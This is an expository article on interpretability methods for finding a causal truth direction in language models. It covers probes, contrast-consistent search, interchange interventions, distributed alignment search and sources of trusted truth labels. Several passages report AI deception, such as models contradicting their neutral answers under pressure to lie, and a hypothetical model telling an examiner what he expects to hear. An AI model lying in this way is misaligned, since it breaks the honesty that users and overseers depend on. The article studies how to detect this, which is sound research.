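# Counterfactual pairs with trusted truth values in the search for a causal truth direction

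## Truth directions, label-free search and the test by intervention

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity along which true and false statements take different values. Researchers look for such directions because a model may repeat a popular misconception, or write what a rater will like, even when its internal state separates the true statement from the false one. Candidate directions are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that a candidate tracks truth and that the model's answers depend on it. One way to show this is to replace the candidate's value for one statement with its value for another, then check whether the model's answer changes as it should if the truth value had changed. Each check needs a counterfactual pair, which consists of two statements and the answer the model should give after the replacement. The investigator has to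 know that answer beforehand, which requires at least some trusted truth values.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is 4,096 numbers long. An activation can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, which is the activation's reading along that direction. If the reading is high for "The city of Paris is in France" and low for "The city of Paris is in Japan", and the same pattern holds for many other cities, the direction is a candidate truth direction.

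Researchers usually find a truth direction with a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the standard method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They collect the activation at the last token of each statement, the full stop, because the activation there can include information from the whole sentence. They then subtract the average activation and fit one weight per entry so that the weighted sum, converted to a value between 0 and 1, predicts the label. The fitted weights are the direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses an even simpler method that needs no fitting, in which the direction is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones.

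Marks and Tegmark trained such probes only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger Llama-2 models they studied, the probes then classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. But when Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities, it failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, it labeled nearly all the true negated statements false and nearly all the false ones true, and this problem disappeared only in the middle layers. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall, and much less reliable when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

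Even a perfect probe would show only that truth is decodable, meaning that someone with the right weights can compute it from the activation. It would not show that the model itself computes anything from it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limit to the procedure, in which the investigator runs the model, stores the activations and fits the probe to the stored copies without reference to the task the model was performing. The probe may therefore pick up information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

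The best-known demonstration is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which studied grammatical properties in BERT, an early Google language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on BERT's activations was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased this information by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process with new probes until no linear probe beat guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.0% before the erasure and 94.2% after it. Erasing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in the same way cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it by only a few points. Linear probes could therefore read both properties, but only parts of speech mattered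 for the output at that stage of the network. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT had already used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar result from varying the training task. Probes predicted a property such as tense about as accurately from models trained on a task that didn't require it as from models trained on one that did.

### Searching without labels

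A linear probe needs labelled statements. For cities an atlas supplies them, but the interest in truth directions comes largely from questions that have no atlas. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out the worry. A model trained to imitate people will reproduce their errors, and a model trained on people's ratings may learn to make errors that raters cannot detect. A probe fitted to the same people's labels is open to the same objection. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) puts some figures on this, for a task at which pretrained models far outdo people. Labels from five human annotators were right 60% of the time. A method that used no human labels reached 80%, as good as the result with correct labels. (The human labels were perfectly consistent, incidentally, and still wrong two times in five.)

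Burns and colleagues proposed replacing the labels with a logical constraint, that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that satisfies this constraint.

The investigator writes each question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", or equivalently takes a statement and its negation. The model processes both, and the investigator records the two activations. Next comes a correction. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the investigator subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second. A linear probe then turns each corrected activation into a score between 0 and 1, which one would like to read as the probability that the text is true. Call the two scores $p^+$ and $p^-$.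 Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and the second penalizes low confidence. Suppose a probe gives "The city of Paris is in France" a score of 0.9 and "The city of Paris is not in France" a score of 0.2. The scores should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the first term is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller score, or 0.04, which brings the total to 0.05. A probe that scored both statements 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless, so the second term penalizes it by 0.25.

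If the scores are swapped, so that the statement gets 0.2 and its negation 0.9, the loss is again 0.05. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. They also sketch a way to choose between the readings without labels, using conjunctions.

The results showed that a label-free probe could, at least sometimes, be more accurate than the model's own answers. Averaged over ten data sets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In an experiment that bore directly on the motive for CCS, Burns and colleagues put a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of the answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model,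 from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed between 82% and 84%.

### What else satisfies the loss

The argument for CCS rested on the idea that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this kind of consistency is easy to achieve. Questions can be split into two groups in any way, for example by whether they have an even number of letters. If a probe scores the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 for every question in the first group, and does the reverse for the second, each pair of scores adds up to 1 and the smaller score is always 0. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible. A hundred questions can be assigned to the two groups in $2^{100}$ ways, all with zero loss.

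Their second theorem covers imperfect probes and uses a corrected loss that treats high and low scores alike. Replacing both scores of a pair by one minus themselves leaves this loss unchanged. Any probe's classification can therefore be turned into any other, with exactly the same loss, by flipping the scores on the questions where the two differ.

These are existence results, as Farquhar and colleagues say. A linear probe cannot express every sorting, but with several thousand weights and a few hundred training pairs, it can still fit a great many arbitrary sortings of those pairs. Training won't necessarily find an arbitrary one. The sorting it finds depends on which feature stands out in the activations, which has to be determined by experiment.

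One experiment gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The modified prompts introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated after each review that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS recovered the sentiment of the reviews from the original prompts, but with the modified prompts it recovered Alice's opinion and largely lost the sentiment. Two standard clustering methods did the same. A probe trained with labels could still recover the sentiment, so the correct answer was still present in the activations but less prominent than Alice's opinion. In a simpler version, each prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", and many CCS runs sorted the reviews perfectly by that word.

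Farquhar and colleagues point out that their data fit two explanations equally well. CCS may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, or the probe may only detect whether the word attributed to Alice matches the word at the end of the prompt. Under either explanation, the probe isn't tracking the sentiment of the review.

Later work suggests why CCS tends to find the most prominent feature. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes with one of the two loss terms switched off. On statements about cities, the confidence term alone gave 98% accuracy and the consistency term alone gave 70%. The confidence term rewards extreme scores, which a probe gets most easily by pointing along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is the main thing that differs within a pair, but it can lead the probe to a different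 feature when that feature is more prominent than truth. The problem extends beyond CCS. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found no label-free technique that coped reliably with salient features other than truth.

### Asking what the model uses

Negation consistency cannot distinguish truth from the other features that satisfy it. A further requirement is that the model use the feature to produce its answer, not just that the feature can be decoded. If a model arrives at TRUE or FALSE through some internal variable, changing that variable should change the answer. A direction that only registers "Banana" or "Shed" should fail this test, because the model's answer should not depend on it. A direction that tracks Alice's opinion could pass, because the model might well rely on her opinion. The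 test therefore rules out some features but does not guarantee that only truth remains.

Some probes do poorly on this requirement even when they are trained with labels. Marks and Tegmark added their probes' directions to the activations of false statements, or subtracted them from the activations of true ones. They measured how far the model's answer moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the false statements exactly like true ones (or the reverse). In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, a direction fitted to city statements in the usual way scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for the opposite. The difference between the average activations of true and false statements, computed from the same data, scored 0.77 and 0.90. The two probes classified the test statements about equally well, so accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer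 either. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most of the gap in intervention scores disappeared.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split inside a single truth probe whose direction affects the answers of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations down into many smaller learned features. The model's answers were sensitive to some of the features that weighed heavily in the probe, and removing those flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe alone flipped about 6%.

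Adding a direction is a rather crude intervention, because the investigator has to choose how much of it to add. An interchange intervention instead uses a value that the model itself computed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes it using a base input, whose processing the investigator alters, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value.

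An experiment by Marks and Tegmark shows how this goes. The base is a prompt with two worked examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request to say whether the statement is true. The source is the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. The investigator runs the model on the source and saves the activation at one layer and one token, say the full stop after "Canada". Then the model runs on the Chicago prompt, except that when it reaches that layer and that token, the saved activation from the Toronto run goes in. The remaining layers carry on as normal. If the full stop holds the verdict on the statement, and if the later layers use it, the model should now lean towards TRUE, although the text in front of it still places Chicago in Canada. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, swaps at the end of the statement did push the answer that way. (So did swaps at the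 name of the city, presumably because they replace Chicago with Toronto before the model has judged anything.)

This swap moves the whole activation. To test a direction, one swaps only the value along that direction, and the direction can also be trained on such swaps. In both cases, the result is meaningful only because the investigator knew in advance what should happen. Geiger and colleagues get the expected answer from a small explicit model of the task, which they wrote themselves and so understand completely, and they run the experiment to find out the network's answer. For truth, the small model might be "answer TRUE if the statement is true". Working out what it predicts after a swap requires knowing which statements are true, for example that Toronto is in Canada.

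CCS was an attempt to find a truth direction without using known answers, so that it could be applied to questions whose answers nobody knows. The causal test could help to choose among the features that CCS does not rule out, but it needs known answers, and it is an open question where those would come from.

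## How a pair of statements trains a direction

Replacing Chicago's activation with Toronto's changes everything encoded at that point in the model, whether or not it relates to truth. To find a direction, the investigator swaps only the part of the activation that lies along a candidate direction, compares the model's answer with the answer it should give, and adjusts the direction to bring the two closer. Repeating this over many pairs trains the direction. The answer the model should give comes from a small explicit model of the task, called the high-level model.

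### The high-level model

The high-level model for truth has three variables: the statement, its truth value $T$, and the answer. $T$ is true if the statement is true, and the answer is TRUE if $T$ is true and FALSE if it isn't. A language model is presumably more complicated inside, but the hypothesis is that part of its activation plays the role of $T$ somewhere between reading the statement and giving the answer.

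The investigator can also make a swap in the high-level model. They run the model on the source and record the value of $T$, then run it on the base and replace $T$ with the recorded value before applying the second rule. For the base "The city of Chicago is in Canada", $T$ is initially false. The source, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", gives the value true, so after the swap the second rule outputs TRUE. This output is the counterfactual answer, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines as what would have happened if one variable had taken a different value and "everything else remained the same".

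All of this can be done on paper before running the language model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) lists distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that trains directions on such swaps, and three later variants. All four take their training targets from a high-level model.

### Where to make the swap

A language model has thousands of places where $T$ might be, one for each combination of layer and token. Marks and Tegmark narrowed them down by repeating the Toronto swap, a technique called patching, at each token and layer. Each time, they recorded the log probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE.

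In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, three groups of activations stood out. One is at the name of the city and probably encodes which city it is. Another encodes the answer, since feeding these activations straight into the model's output stage gives words such as "true" and "TRUE". The third lies between them, at the last word of the statement and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this group stores the statement's truth value. In their later experiments on this model, they used the activations at the full stop in layer 15, the latest layer in the group.

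The location where information about a statement gathers varies with the model and the kind of statement, so an investigator has to check it again whenever either changes. In the two smaller Llama-2 models, this information gathered at the full stop for statements about both cities and Spanish vocabulary. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it did so only for statements about cities.

### Swapping along one direction

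Let $h_b$ be the activation from the base, $h_s$ the activation from the source at the same layer and token, and $u$ a direction of length 1. The interchange along $u$ replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + u\,\big(u \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)$$

The dot product $u \cdot (h_s - h_b)$ is the source's reading along $u$ minus the base's. The formula adds that much of $u$ to the base, so the new activation has the source's reading along $u$ and keeps the base's components perpendicular to $u$. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use this formula to study English grammar, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses it to study grammar in multilingual models.

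A two-dimensional example shows how it behaves. Suppose the first coordinate encodes truth, so the model answers TRUE when it is positive and FALSE when it is negative. The second encodes something irrelevant, such as how well known the city is. Let $h_b = (-2, 3)$ represent a false statement and $h_s = (2, -1)$ a true one. The difference $h_s - h_b$ is $(4, -4)$.

| Direction $u$ | $u \cdot (h_s - h_b)$ | New activation | Answer |
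|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $4$ | $(2, 3)$ | TRUE |
| $(0, 1)$ | $-4$ | $(-2, -1)$ | FALSE |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $0$ | $(-2, 3)$ | FALSE |

Swapping along $(1, 0)$ gives the base the source's truth value and keeps the base's own second coordinate, as intended. Swapping along $(0, 1)$ changes the irrelevant feature but not the answer. The diagonal points partly towards truth, yet swapping along it has no effect because the base and the source happen to have the same value along it, about 0.71. With a different source, $(2, 3)$, swapping along the diagonal would move the base to $(0, 5)$, taking it halfway to true but also changing its second coordinate. So one failed swap doesn't show that a direction is unrelated to truth.

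A successful swap on one pair doesn't show that a direction is the truth direction either. Suppose the model becomes more confident in TRUE as the first coordinate grows. The best direction for this pair alone is tilted 22.5 degrees away from $(1, 0)$, at roughly $(0.92, -0.38)$. Swapping along it moves the base to $(2.83, 1.00)$, further into TRUE than swapping along $(1, 0)$ does, because it also uses a difference in the second coordinate that has nothing to do with truth. A second pair with the same base and the source $(2, 7)$ favors a direction tilted equally far the other way, and training on both pairs gives $(1, 0)$. Real activations have thousands of irrelevant coordinates, so training needs many pairs in which these vary independently of truth.

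The formula also gives the same result for $u$ and $-u$, so the swaps, like the CCS loss, don't determine which end of the direction means "true". But here the sources' truth values are known, so the investigator can check which end the true ones fall on.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues designed DAS to find the direction by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. For a single direction and the statements about cities, it works like this:

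1. Choose a layer and a token, such as layer 15 and the full stop, and start from a random $u$ of length 1.
2. Run the model on the source and save $h_s$.
3. Run the model on the base, put $h_{\text{new}}$ in place of $h_b$, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the result with the counterfactual answer using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the altered model gives to that answer.
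5. Compute how the loss would change with each entry of $u$, shift $u$ slightly in the direction that lowers it, and rescale $u$ to length 1.
6. Repeat with other pairs until the loss stops falling.

If the altered model gives TRUE a probability of 0.2 on the Chicago prompt, the loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so DAS can only search for a direction that already affects the answer in the right way, not train the model to use a truth value.

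The original version of DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation space and assigns some of the rotated axes to each variable, which takes a lot of computation. For Alpaca, an instruction-following model with activations of 4,096 numbers, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had to learn a rotation with 16.8 million entries. The paper also added a way to learn how many axes a variable needs, and called the result Boundless DAS. *RAVEL* (2024) reduces the computation by learning only the axes that the variable uses. For one truth direction in a model of Alpaca's size, it learns 4,096 numbers.

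After training, the investigator tests the direction on held-out pairs. Interchange accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the altered model gives the counterfactual answer. Investigators usually choose the layer and token by trial and error. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) train separately at every layer and at a few hand-picked tokens, then report the result for the best layer and the average across layers.

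### What training on swaps adds

A probe also uses labels, which raises the question of what the swaps add. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared probes with swaps on a different variable, the year of a person's birth. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts ending in "was born in 19", so that the next digit shows the decade the model predicts. Then they used the formula above to swap one direction of the activation at the person's name. The target was the decade of the source person's birth, which they took from a database.

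An ordinary least-squares probe predicted the birth years more accurately than any other direction they tried, but swapping along it had almost no effect on the answer. The mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention (a root-mean-square error of about 3.7 decades). DAS reduced it to 6.4 (about 2.5 decades). The two directions were nearly perpendicular, at 85 degrees apart. Emneby and colleagues attribute the failure to the probe's large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary, where small chance correlations with the target strongly influence the fit.

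A fairly simple fix was to penalize large weights in the probe. This brought the error down to 7.1 and the probe's direction within 26 degrees of the DAS direction, provided that the researchers chose the penalty's strength by its effect on swaps. They measured both figures on the same prompts they used for fitting. The theory covers numerical targets such as years, whereas a truth probe usually predicts yes or no. Still, the experiment shows that the same labels can produce a direction the model uses or one it doesn't use, depending on what the fitting optimizes.

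Some of the strength of DAS evidently comes from its freedom to find any direction that moves a model's output the right way. Arora and colleagues trained directions for 29 grammatical tasks in the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, with 400 pairs per task for training and 100 for testing. DAS changed the models' outputs far more than a linear probe did. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average log odds ratio, their measure of the effect, was 9.95 for DAS and 3.42 for the probe. But DAS could also make a model produce arbitrary outputs unrelated to the grammar. After the researchers adjusted for this ability, the probe scored higher, 3.79 to 2.48, as it did in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

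That freedom has limits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for the carried digit in addition, with 1,024 training pairs. Interchange accuracy on 64 held-out pairs was 1.6% (one pair) for one version of the model and 12.5% (eight pairs) for another. Mueller and colleagues also got poor results for carrying, although DAS was the best method overall in their comparison. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no straight direction can capture. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the high-level model is wrong or the search has failed.

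### Only the source needs a label

For statements about cities, there are four combinations of truth values, and the high-level model gives a counterfactual answer for each.

| Base | Source | Answer before the swap | Counterfactual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | TRUE | TRUE |
| True | False | TRUE | FALSE |
| False | True | FALSE | TRUE |
| False | False | FALSE | FALSE |

The last column is a copy of the source column. Let $T(b)$ and $T(s)$ be the truth values of the base and source, and let $f$ be the rule that turns a truth value into an answer. Before the swap, the answer is $f(T(b))$. The swap replaces $T(b)$ with $T(s)$, so the answer becomes $f(T(s))$, which does not depend on the base's truth value.

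The same thing happens in the other experiments. Emneby and colleagues need the source person's birth year but not the base person's. Arora and colleagues train the direction so that, after the swap, the unchanged model continues "The author near the senators" with "are", because the source has "authors" instead of "author".

The base therefore needs no truth label, and it can even be a question that nobody can answer. For example, the base could be "There is life under the ice of Europa", followed by a request to say whether the statement is true. The counterfactual answer is TRUE if the source is "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and FALSE if the source is "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Both pairs can go into the training set without anyone knowing whether the Europa statement is true. The unaltered model gives only one answer to the Europa question, so using both sources guarantees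 that at least one pair tests whether the swap can change that answer.

A few things become harder without a label on the base. Mueller and colleagues drop every example on which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly, but nobody can check the model's answer about Europa. The derivation also assumes that the model handles the Europa question in the same way as the statements about cities, storing a truth value in the same place for later layers to use. If it doesn't, the swap will fail for reasons unrelated to the direction. A successful swap also doesn't reveal what the model had stored about Europa, because the swap deletes it. To find that out, the investigator has to measure the unaltered base along the finished direction.

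The table also shows why interchange accuracy means little unless we know the mix of pairs. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the model answers every unaltered statement correctly. A useless direction that never changes an answer then scores 50%, because the answer shouldn't change in half the pairs. If the base and source always differ in truth value, as the grammatical features do in Arora and colleagues' pairs, the same direction scores zero. Pairs with equal truth values are still worth including because they reveal directions that change the answer when it should stay the same.

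### When the base has a truth value of its own to contribute

The base's label doesn't affect the expected answer after the swap, because the swap replaces the only truth value that the answer depends on. This condition can fail for compound statements, where the answer can depend on more than one truth value. Geiger and colleagues explain DAS with a high-level model that takes two inputs and outputs true only if both are true. Marks and Tegmark's data include statements that combine two claims in this way, beginning "It is the case both that".

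Suppose the base is "It is the case both that the city of Chicago is in Canada and that there is life under the ice of Europa". Call the two parts A and B, and suppose the investigator swaps only the truth value of A. With a false source, the answer should be FALSE whatever the facts about Europa. With a true source, the answer should match the truth value of B, so the investigator can't write down a target without knowing B. Keeping only the false sources would avoid this problem, but the target would then always be FALSE, and a direction that pushed every answer towards FALSE would pass. If "or" joins the two parts, a true source makes the answer TRUE whatever B is, and the investigator needs to know B only when the source is false.

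Wu and colleagues' experiment has this structure, with prices in place of facts. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. In the high-level model that fitted well, one variable records whether the price is above the lower limit and another whether it is below the upper limit. Suppose the investigator replaces only the base's lower-limit variable with the source's. If the base price is 3.50, the answer becomes "Yes" when the source price is above the lower limit and "No" otherwise. If the base price is 9.50, the answer stays "No" for any source price. The missing information is easy to get here, since anyone can see that 9.50 is more than 8.55.

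(The same experiment gives a sense of scale for interchange accuracy. Alpaca itself got 85% of the questions right, and the accounts based on price limits matched or exceeded that figure. Two rival accounts peaked at about 72%, which sounds respectable until one learns that random rotations scored about 60% for them.)

When the base is a negated statement, the expected output depends on which truth value the swap replaces. Suppose the base is "It is not the case that the city of Chicago is in Canada" and the source is true. The output should be FALSE if the swap replaces the truth value of the inner statement, and TRUE if it replaces the truth value of the whole sentence. The investigator doesn't need a truth label for the base in either case, but has to know which of the two values the model represents at the chosen token.

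### Adding and removing a vector

Another way to train a truth direction does without a source. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, look for a vector that makes the model answer "Yes" when they add it to the activations of false statements, and "No" when they remove it from the activations of true ones. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, whose results *MURANO* (2026) reproduced to within 0.03, also alter statements whose truth values the investigators know, but they do so only to test directions that come from probes. Yu and colleagues train the vector on the intervention itself. They minimize a weighted sum of three terms:

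$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{ablate}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{retain}}$$

$$L_{\text{add}} = -\frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{false}}} \log \hat{y}(x + v)$$

$$L_{\text{ablate}} = -\frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{true}}} \log\big[1 - \hat{y}(x - v(v \cdot x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $v$ is the vector, $D_{\text{false}}$ and $D_{\text{true}}$ are the sets of false and true statements, and $\hat{y}$ is the probability of "Yes" after the intervention. $L_{\text{add}}$ is small when adding $v$ makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and $L_{\text{ablate}}$ is small when removing the component along $v$ makes it answer "No" to true ones. $L_{\text{retain}}$, which is included to limit side effects, measures how much the intervention changes the first 30 tokens of the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

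This recipe requires truth labels for the statements that don't need them in the swap. An investigator who doesn't know whether "There is life on Europa" is true can't decide whether to add the vector to that statement or remove it.

The target answer for removal is also less principled than a counterfactual answer. In the two-dimensional example, removing the component along $(1, 0)$ from the true activation $(2, -1)$ leaves $(0, -1)$, exactly on the border between TRUE and FALSE. A swap with the false activation would have changed the first coordinate to $-2$. The high-level model has no rule for a statement whose truth value is missing, so the target "No" is a choice made by Yu and colleagues.

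They used statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and five models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They also looked for sets of up to five perpendicular vectors for which any mixture with non-negative weights would have the same effect. The set of all such mixtures is called a cone. They measured the answer-switching rate, which is the share of correctly answered prompts on which the intervention makes the answer wrong. Each figure below is a percentage averaged over random mixtures from the cone.

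| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

A single direction switched nearly all the answers in every model. The column reporting this result is labelled "DIM", for difference in means, so the direction may be the plain difference between average activations rather than a vector trained with the three-term loss. Switching rates stayed high up to five dimensions in the larger models but dropped sharply in the two smallest. Interventions worked best at the last token and about 60% to 75% of the way through the layers, and responses to unrelated instructions changed little.

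Yu and colleagues take the larger cones as evidence that truth has several independent components. They point out that only one vector in each cone overlaps with the difference in means. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the other vectors are perpendicular to that difference to within about one part in a hundred million. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the fitting procedure probably made the vectors perpendicular, and the lack of overlap is weak evidence about how the model represents truth. The switching rates are better evidence, though they count any change from a right answer to a wrong one, whatever caused it.

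This method uses trusted truth values, although Yu and colleagues write that they do not label the statements beforehand and instead use the model's own "Yes" or "No" as the supervision signal. In their loss, the target is always "Yes" for statements in the false set and "No" for statements in the true set, and both sets come from published data with truth labels. The unaltered model's output supplies a target only in $L_{\text{retain}}$, which has nothing to do with truth.

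In these experiments, sorting the statements by the model's own answers instead of by their trusted truth values would have produced nearly the same two sets, because the models answered almost every statement correctly. The sets would differ on statements that the model gets wrong. Training on the model's own answers there would produce a vector that reverses the model's answers, whether or not they are correct.

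## What makes a truth value trusted

A trusted truth value is a true or false label that the investigator has good reason to believe and that does not depend on the answers of the model under study. When the label differs from the model's answer, the investigator has to know exactly what the label records.

### Four meanings of "true"

The word "true" next to a statement may mean that the statement is true, that the model represents it as true, that the model says it is true, or that people believe it. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, because there is no aether, but physicists in 1880 generally believed it. A language model can represent the statement as true or false, and can say that it is true or false.

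| Situation | In fact | Model represents | Model says | Physicists in 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers a plain question | False | False | False | True |
| The same model plays Charles Darwin | False | False | True | True |
| A model has trained on forged physics textbooks | False | True | True | True |
| The forged-textbook model tells an examiner what he expects to hear | False | True | False | True |

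Any two of the last four columns disagree in at least one row.

The last two rows are invented, but the Darwin row has some evidence behind it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 15 characters from the past, using 300 answers per character. The trained models stayed in character on 98% of questions about who they were. A truth probe then scored false statements that each character would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Training raised these scores by only 0.05. When someone challenged such a claim, the model stood by it 14% of the time. But the scores ended up at 0.43, just on the false side of the midpoint, so "represents it as false" somewhat overstates the result.

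A model's answers also change when a prompt pressures it to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about 1,500 facts, first in a prompt that gave them a reason to lie and then neutrally. Ten leading models of early 2025 contradicted their neutral answers on 27% to 63% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues call the neutral answer the model's belief if it is consistent when they repeat or rephrase the question. But the neutral answer is still the model's output, so a model that gave the same false answer every time would count as honest.

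An interchange intervention transfers whatever truth value the model has stored for the source, which may differ from the actual one. A trusted label records the actual truth value, so it gives the right counterfactual answer only for sources where the two agree.

### Facts from reference works

Marks and Tegmark took their cities from Geonames, a public database of place names. They kept cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognized countries, and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. Each remaining city appears in one true statement and one false one, for a total of about 1,500 statements. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. Otherwise a country with many large cities, such as China, would occur mostly in true statements, and a probe could do well by detecting only the word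 "China".

Their Spanish-English set is smaller, at 354 statements. They started from a list of common Spanish words and gave half of them the correct translation and half a random wrong one. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then went through the set by hand and deleted words with several good translations.

Even such careful rules let through an occasional doubtful case. One of the two city statements that Marks and Tegmark print as examples, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", is labeled true. Most governments agree, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it, and a model's training data presumably includes both versions.

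A more general weakness is that the selection rules tie truth to common belief. An investigator trusts an atlas partly because everyone who has checked agrees with it. Marks and Tegmark accept that their statements can't separate "true" from "uncontroversial", "widely believed" or "believed by educated people".

### Truths that can be computed

Statements about numbers can be labeled true or false without looking anything up. Marks and Tegmark compared the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten. These 45 numbers give 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y", exactly half of them true. Mueller and colleagues similarly generated about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions by listing every pair of numbers with up to two digits and putting each pair into several wordings.

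Computed labels don't rest on anyone's opinion. Hardly anyone has a prior belief about whether 4,817 times 6,293 is 30,313,381, which is correct, so a statement like this can separate truth from popular belief, unlike a statement about Paris. But the model may not have done the multiplication either, in which case it has no truth value for a swap to change. Mueller and colleagues found that even on sums of numbers with at most two digits, accuracy ranged from zero for GPT-2 Small to 96% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemma-2-2B at 65%. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are less reliable when a model has to compute intermediate results, which is consistent with this concern.

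Proof checkers extend this source to much harder mathematics. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so an investigator can trust the theorem without being able to follow the proof. To label a statement false, the investigator needs a proof of its negation, since failing to prove a statement doesn't show that it is false. Errors can still enter in the translation between the formal statement and the English one. Lean's main library defines division by zero to give zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem there. An investigator who translated it as "one divided by zero is zero" would label that sentence true, although division by zero is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.

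### Truth fixed by the text

An investigator can also make a statement true by stipulation. If a prompt describes a picture of children playing in water, "The children are wet" is true of that picture, and no outside source could contradict it. Such labels are easy to produce, but they help find a truth direction only if the truth value the model stores matches the one the prompt sets.
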